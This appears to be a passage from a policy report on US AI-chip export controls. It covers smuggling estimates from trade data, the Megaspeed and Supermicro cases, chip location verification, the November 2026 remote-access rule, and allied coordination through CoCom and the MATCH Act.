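Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without guessing a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Smugglers would create this gap if they hid the servers from Malaysian customs, which might stop the shipments, but declared them truthfully to Chinese customs, which has no reason to stop them.

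If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, this single route would have carried roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, or about 30% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

But such gaps can have innocent causes. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, whereas Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If Malaysia records exports as Taiwan does, a server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through a distributor in Singapore would count as Malaysian in China's records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. The customs code for servers also covers ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. Importers often include freight and insurance in the declared value, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January, but these factors are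 unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Legal trade through third countries could explain much more of it, and an analyst could test this by looking for matching shipments in Singapore's and Hong Kong's records.

Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, point to a much larger mismatch. The server imports that China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. They say this shows only that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers.

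The argument from prices is stronger. In 2026 the Indonesian and Malaysian trade data implied an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server. Eight licensed H200s would cost $216,000 at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, and eight of the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies can buy legally would cost about $93,000, so legal chips don't easily explain that average. However, a customs "unit" may not always be a single server, and a full rack of ordinary servers could cost as much.

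SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electricity use, so the computing power depends on the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B200s, at about 2 kilowatts each, they would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median estimate, which only runs through the end of 2025. Outsiders can't check the claim, because it rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but it hasn't published figures for them.

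C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used a narrower method, counting only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records. It said its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Customs officers have intercepted only a little of this trade. In June 2026 Malaysia seized 72 servers, worth about US$13 million and declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another falsely declared shipment that October. Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade records for 2024 and 2025. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for US-origin AI chips only in 2025, so its officers have had little practice.

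### Megaspeed and the criminal cases

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

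The joint statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion had happened. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

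The main public evidence against Megaspeed is a discrepancy in its chip count. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in a warehouse or with another buyer.

According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia also told US officials that its hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. The matching numbers suggest, but don't prove, that these were the same chips. If so, Nvidia was checking against an incomplete list, and could have been sincere when it told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, but didn't say how many chips it had found there. Two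 of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware.

The "no sell" list did not end Megaspeed's supply either. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that the company imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says its ban has been in place since June 2025 and that Commerce has allowed it to send only parts and replacements.

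Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November 2026, changed his account of Megaspeed within two days (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). On 1 December, he told two House committees in writing that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In his 3 December statement for the Senate Banking Committee, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, which would still be true if investigators proved diversion. He also left out an earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws.

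Huang told senators at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His admission about smuggling in general is significant, but it doesn't establish what Megaspeed did.

The largest criminal case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors charged several of its employees with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China through brokers, because the front company could not store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as smuggled to China.

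The Hao Global case is much smaller, but the evidence for it is stronger. A plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. These chips account for less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases.

Chinese documents have also provided evidence. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that a borrower in Shanghai pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a $14 million loan. Another record lists a GB200 server at the same facility and names Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A Gigabyte spokesman said at a press conference that the company had shipped the equipment to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If the loan records and Gigabyte's account are both accurate, the rack reached Shanghai despite being licensed for export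 to Malaysia.

| Case | Amount | Main public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal | Diversion, admitted |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers | Indictment | Formal charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | Trade records and Nvidia's site checks | Chips unaccounted for |
| Shanghai loan | One GB300 rack and a GB200 server | Chinese financing records | Equipment apparently in China, route unclear |

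The Justice Department says it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Sellers, inspectors and penalties

Chip designers and server makers know who places an order, who pays for it and who later asks for repairs, so they can often spot a suspicious buyer before BIS does. CNAS recommends that they screen buyers more carefully and require their distributors to do the same. It also proposes that exporters notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. In the Megaspeed case, these notices would have given BIS its own list of the chips that Nvidia's partners sold.

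Sellers profit from each sale, so they have little reason to look hard for smuggling unless they fear punishment. Nvidia created a board committee on export controls and two new executive posts only after the Megaspeed scandal broke. It also expanded its use of Fleet Intelligence, an anti-smuggling tool it had introduced in 2025.

BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion had a faster effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. This probably stopped some smuggling, but it also hurt legitimate buyers.

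Inspections are another option, but they don't always work. In one case that CNAS and Epoch AI both cite, a broker arranged a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to the site to check that the equipment was properly installed, but the inspection apparently didn't expose the scheme.

An inspector with a complete list of serial numbers can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking 30 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, checking ten would have given a 99% chance. But if Nvidia's own list left out those same 50,000 chips, sampling from it could not have revealed that they were missing.

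BIS has had little money for this work. CNAS put BIS's total budget at $191 million in 2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million. About $55 million a year went to export enforcement, and that amount had shrunk in real terms even as BIS took on the controls on Russia and AI chips. By comparison, CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

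More money might not have been enough in the Megaspeed case. BIS inspected the company in June 2025 but did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later. BIS may have waited to protect the criminal investigation, but Megaspeed kept importing chips during the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that the company was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce and Justice called the investigation "excellent work" in their joint statement.

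Penalties have to be large to deter smuggling if most of it goes unnoticed. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers could therefore make at least $50 million before other costs. If the authorities catch one such deal in four, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the average deal unprofitable. CNAS thinks several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties that large.

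A front company with no assets can't pay a $200 million fine, and its owners may live where American courts can't reach them. Fines work better against server makers and chip designers, which have money and want to stay in business. The Commerce Department says it has increased monetary penalties across all its export cases to 18 times their level under the Biden administration.

Rewards for informants look like one of the cheapest remedies. Smuggling servers requires brokers, warehouse workers, drivers and engineers, any of whom could report it. CNAS suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets and gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. It had paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. At the same rates, a $200 million fine for chip smuggling would earn an informant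 $20 million to $60 million. One tip can also expose a smuggler's earlier deals. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a programme in April 2025. BIS would still need enough staff to sort useful tips from false ones.

### How a chip can prove where it is

CNAS also recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One way to do this is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

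1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures the delay.

The delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast, so a more cautious limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

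For a chip registered in Malaysia, the server could be in Singapore. Even the cautious limit excludes mainland China, whose nearest parts are well over 1,500 kilometres away. Congestion and indirect routes can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler therefore can't pass the test by slowing the connection down, though an honest owner may fail it and need a server nearby. The test depends on the chip's key staying secret, since someone who copied the key could answer from another machine.

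Near China's borders, a 10-millisecond limit is too loose, because a chip in southern China could respond to a server in Hanoi within that time. A limit of 1 millisecond, or about 100 kilometres, would exclude China, but to meet it, a chip would have to be close to the server and on a very direct connection.

CNAS proposes that BIS make regular location checks a condition of export licences. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled to China, but it may also be broken or switched off. BIS would still know which chip to look for and who exported it. The results would also give analysts a much better basis for estimating smuggling than detection rates for tax evasion. Location checks would not reveal who was using a chip remotely.

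### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By 8 December 2026, the act was part of the House's annual defence bill, which was not yet law but which Bloomberg expected Congress to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

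The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of a location check. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that "periodic" is too weak, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or with very little notice.

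Commerce could also rely on the companies' own statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This would be the cheapest option but probably the worst, given how unreliable Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips reportedly was.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. The basic physics is simple, so the harder problems are probably protecting the keys and running enough servers in the right places.

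A more serious objection is that any new remote function gives hackers something to attack. A flaw in the location software could affect millions of chips at once, including those in American data centres. Designers can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by keeping the function small, letting outside experts examine it and giving it no access to the customer's data or models.

Foreign buyers may also worry that Washington could use the same channel to spy on them or switch their chips off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. A location check doesn't require the ability to spy or to disable chips, and Congress could forbid Commerce from requiring a remote off switch. Buyers would still have to trust later Congresses to keep that ban. Some might prefer Chinese chips for this reason, but Huawei can't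 yet make enough for its customers in China.

Privacy is less of a concern for large data centres, whose locations are usually public or known to the chip supplier. Learning that a rack is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore reveals very little about its owner. Privacy matters more for individuals, because some gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, exceed BIS's performance limit. Congress or Commerce could exempt cards sold one at a time to consumers, but that would give smugglers a reason to buy more of them.

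## Controlling rented computing power

A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, even if the chip's location has been verified. The company sends its data and programs to the chip, which runs the computations and returns the results. Until November 2026, US rules allowed this even with chips that required a licence to ship to China.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands, but a company that rents out a chip keeps it. In January 2009 BIS wrote in an advisory opinion that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could run on an American server but not download.

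The 2009 opinion became far more important once BIS restricted AI chips. After November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia couldn't buy H100s without a US licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

Chinese companies have used this freedom on a large scale. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

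### How much Chinese companies rent

Only the cloud companies know how many chips their Chinese customers use, and they don't publish the number. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power. This what-if calculation assumes that Chinese customers use "a modest share" of American cloud capacity, and the result depends almost entirely on that share.

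By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, so 60% more would be about 1.1 million, or less than 6% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide. Renting 3% of the world total would add about a third to Chinese companies' own supply, and renting 10% would more than double it.

Publicly known deals fall far short of 1.1 million. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, so reaching 1.1 million would take more than 30 contracts of that size. This is only weak evidence against a high figure, because neither side has to announce a rental contract.

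Another approach is to estimate how much computing power Chinese AI companies need and subtract what they have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means, and a companion article estimated how much computing power Chinese models needed for training and everyday use. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would leave almost nothing to rent, unless the first count already included chips abroad. But the demand estimate involved a lot of guessing, as its author admits, and a 20% error would be 560,000 H100-equivalents. Renting could therefore be a bigger source of computing power for China than smuggling, or a much smaller one.

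### The licence for data centres

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

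The text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where almost everyone else writes "AI", because an executive order changed the official term, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

Under the rule, BIS controls the chips rather than treating rental as an export. An exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. A data centre that later starts serving such customers needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The de minimis exemption doesn't apply, so the rule still covers American chips in foreign-made servers.

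The limit allows fewer chips than it might seem to. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so the 758th H100 crosses the line. With newer chips, the number is much smaller:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

The B300's TPP comes from the chip's dense 4-bit speed in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, about 15,000 trillion operations a second. A data centre could rent at most two of these 72-chip racks to Chinese customers without a licence.

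Running 757 H100s takes roughly 1 megawatt, at about 1.4 kilowatts each. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, or an average of about 200 megawatts each. The average site could therefore devote about 0.5% of its power to H100s for Chinese customers before it needed a licence.

That is still enough to train a good model slowly. DeepSeek needed a little under two months to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s. With 757 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, it would have needed about five months. Training Grok 4 on 757 H100s would take more than ten years, even at their full rated speed.

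BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several such sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites together, and to consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

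The 90-day deadline for data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies falls on 17 February 2027. BIS may have threatened to restrict future exports to them because renting was legal when they bought their chips, so it would be hard to punish them for the past, but BIS can still refuse their next order. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of the earlier arrangements, so some operators may challenge BIS.

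Arrangements like Tencent's deal in Japan are at risk. The deal's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the limit. If they are in one data centre or several linked ones, the provider now needs a licence to keep serving Tencent.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it might approve one. A Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad faces a presumption of denial. On paper, BIS still treats renting more leniently than owning.

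The licence requirement has one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems". These choose which products or videos to show each user of a shopping site or social network, and BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. The exemption covers an important part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's business. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

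### The five countries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The second part of the rule, the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, applies regardless of who ends up using the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can receive chips in these countries without a licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to decide. One reason for the difference is that a large American company has more to lose in an American court, but this exemption also gives American clouds a commercial advantage. They still need the other licence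 if they supply Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP from Johor.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded at the same time, would also have favoured American cloud companies. It placed most countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", in a middle tier, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). Each could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could import up to twice as much if it adopted controls like the American ones, but it could not move into the top tier. It could get around the cap by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The rescission also ended the rule's export controls on some models' weights.

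A cap on each country's chips limits renting without requiring anyone to identify the renter. If Megaspeed's 136,000 or more GPUs were H100s or better, that one company imported more than a middle-tier country could have in three years, even with a doubled cap. But the cap also restricted friendly countries that had done nothing to cause concern, and their resentment helped to end it. The new rule does not restrict Switzerland, and depends much more on data centres finding out who their customers are.

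### Early effects

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion. Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted by Mustaffa, said that capital "has not fled the market" but that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", though this is one person's guess. The manager also said that operators sign up early for large amounts of electricity, half of it reserved for Chinese clients, because locking in a low price can be worth more than the penalty for not using the electricity, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Data centres that host social media and online shopping should suffer less,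 partly because of the recommender exemption.

Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Before the rule came out, it was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani then told operators to comply with the rule (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

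Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. But it would not let anyone stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks do not settle the harder question of how Malaysia will treat the chips it imports and who may rent them, which is the main subject of the November rule.

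China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But about a week later, Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for the minerals gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how Washington would enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

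### How a Chinese company could get around the rule

The simplest way around the rule is to hide who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a Singaporean firm with local directors, or through a reseller that leases chips from a data centre and rents them on. BIS anticipated this, so the rule covers indirect access, and data centres have to look for Chinese ownership or control behind their customers. But an exporter, like a foundry, breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so a customer that lies convincingly could still get access.

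Renting chips is easier to hide than buying a server, because there is nothing for a customs officer to find. But a cloud company deals with its customer for years, while a company that sells a server may never hear from the buyer again. The cloud company sees who pays each month, where people log in from and how many chips they use. This gives it a fair chance of finding a disguised Chinese customer if it wants to, but it has little reason to look if it earns much of its income from such customers.

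A Chinese company could also stay within the limit at each of many providers. It might rent 200 B300s from each of 20 unconnected providers, for a total of about 15,000 H100-equivalents. As long as those providers had no other Chinese customers, none of them would need a data-centre licence. This would suit inference much better than training, because it is hard to train one large model on chips at unconnected sites. BIS could respond by limiting each customer's total across all providers, but it would then need every provider to report its Chinese customers.

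The largest gap may be inside the United States. The data-centre licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS says it targets "overseas data centers". A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not exported. If a Chinese company rents that chip, or owns the data centre through an American subsidiary, the new licence requirement doesn't seem to apply. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a dispute over a related case, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

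Much of the capacity of American cloud companies is in the United States, so the rule may not affect a large part of the renting in King's estimate. The rule could even increase renting in the United States, if Chinese customers move from data centers in Johor to ones in Virginia. Congress could close this gap by regulating remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026.

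### The case for letting China rent

There is a good argument that renting is the least bad way for Chinese companies to use American chips. Once an H200 is sold to a buyer in Beijing, BIS has little control over it. A rented chip stays in a country where officials can inspect it, and the owner can record who uses it and cut off their access within minutes. If relations get worse, Washington could end access by letter, without having to recover any chips.

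Renting also has some of the advantages that Nvidia's supporters claim for sales. It brings in money, keeps Chinese programmers on CUDA and takes some customers away from Huawei. It probably also reduces smuggling, since few companies would pay up to twice the normal price for a smuggled server if they could legally rent one. US officials seem to accept part of this argument, because the H200 licences for ByteDance and Tencent reportedly required most of the chips to stay outside mainland China.

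Cutting off a customer that rents chips doesn't take away a model it has already trained. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry a model of that size to China in about an hour and a half. Its owner could then run it on Huawei's chips, and ending the rental would only prevent the next training run.

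Providers can also monitor how much computing power a customer uses more easily than what the customer uses it for. A long job on thousands of tightly connected chips is probably training a model, but the provider can't tell from the job's size and length whether that model will write advertisements or plan cyberattacks. Providers could learn more by inspecting customers' data, but this would drive away customers with legitimate secrets.

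The argument for renting is stronger for inference than for training, because a company that rents chips to run a chatbot loses that capacity as soon as the provider cuts it off, whereas a company that has trained a model keeps the model. BIS could reflect this in its case-by-case review by approving inference more readily and requiring providers to report large training jobs. It would have to check that customers kept to the terms, since the same chips can be used for both training and inference.

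Renting would still add to China's computing power while it lasted, so it suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China better than one that wants to slow China down. The power to cut China off is also less useful if Washington is reluctant to use it. With contracts of five to seven years, a sudden ban would leave data centres in friendly countries with empty halls and loans to repay, and their governments would object.

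## Keeping allies aligned and preparing for retaliation

A country that restricts exports loses sales, sometimes to its own allies. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China, SMIC could try to buy them from Nikon in Japan. The United States can't block these sales alone, because lithography machines and most HBM are made abroad. It has to persuade or compel its allies to cooperate, and China can retaliate against those that do.

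### What each partner gains and loses

The Netherlands has the most to lose from tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. This equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, according to McGuire, whom Senate Democrats quote in *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The Dutch government shares some of Washington's concern about Chinese weapons. The country also relies on the United States for defence, and ASML relies on American parts.

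Japan is closer to China and has more reason to fear its military. But Tokyo Electron earned about 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, and Japanese carmakers need Chinese minerals. In 2024 Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off those minerals if Tokyo tightened its chip controls.

South Korea's main worry is its companies' factories in China, where SK Hynix has made roughly 40% of its DRAM and Samsung a similar share of its flash memory. These plants need American tools to stay competitive. But controls that hold back CXMT protect both companies from a fast-growing Chinese rival, giving South Korea a commercial benefit that the Netherlands doesn't get.

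Taiwan probably has the least reason to refuse. It depends on American weapons and political support, and China provided only about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024. Many Taiwanese worry more about American pressure to move factories to the United States, because they think the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps protect the island.

### What held CoCom together

Western governments faced a similar problem in the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and several European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17, agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item needed the consent of all the others.

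CoCom was not based on a treaty and couldn't punish anyone. Its members cooperated largely because they feared the Soviet Union, and early on also because they needed American aid. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Trade with China caused one of the first splits among CoCom's members. During the Korean War, they had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and came to see the extra controls as pointless, since China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain dropped them without American agreement, and most other members followed.

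The best-known breach of CoCom's controls came in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The companies told their governments that the machines were simpler models that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, and the story became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Congress later barred both companies from the American market for three years. Analysts still dispute how much damage the sale did, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

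CoCom survived the Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. CoCom's rules already covered the machine tools sold to the Soviet Union, just as American rules already covered the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. In both cases a buyer or seller gave false information and nobody checked it well enough.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994 because they had lost their common enemy, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's members can't veto each other's sales, and they need consensus to change the control lists. Russia is a member, so it can block new controls on chip technology. The United States and its partners now get around this by adopting matching controls separately, but each government can then decide how strict its controls are and how quickly to adopt them.

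Today's partners disagree about China far more than CoCom's members disagreed about the Soviet Union, and they trade far more with China than those members did with the Soviet Union. The United States also offers them less in return for their cooperation than it offered CoCom's members.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is an attempt by Congress to force the issue. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. In its original form, it had three main parts:

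- China-wide ban: no supplier could sell immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, or service the ones already there.
- Named companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC would lose access to a much wider range of equipment and support.
- Deadline: allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies' machines, using the foreign direct product rule.

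Lawmakers have since softened the proposal. They removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a version for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give allies 240 days and let Commerce extend that once by up to 60 days. It would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and would expire after five years. It would also replace the servicing ban with a licence requirement. This might not change much for factories making advanced chips, because officials would have to certify that they reviewed those licences under a presumption of denial.

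The June text left ASML little chance of escaping the controls by removing American parts. It set the minimum American content at zero and covered any foreign machine containing chips that were presumably made with American technology. Every lithography machine contains chips, so ASML's machines would still be covered even if it bought its light sources in Europe.

A longer deadline gives Chinese buyers more time to stock up. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold about €8.4 billion of machines, including €1.9 billion (23%) to China. At that rate, China could buy just over €3 billion of machines in 150 days and about €5 billion in 240, though not all would be immersion models. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. The June text required Commerce to explain how it was preventing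 stockpiling, but only if Commerce extended the deadline.

### What ASML could lose

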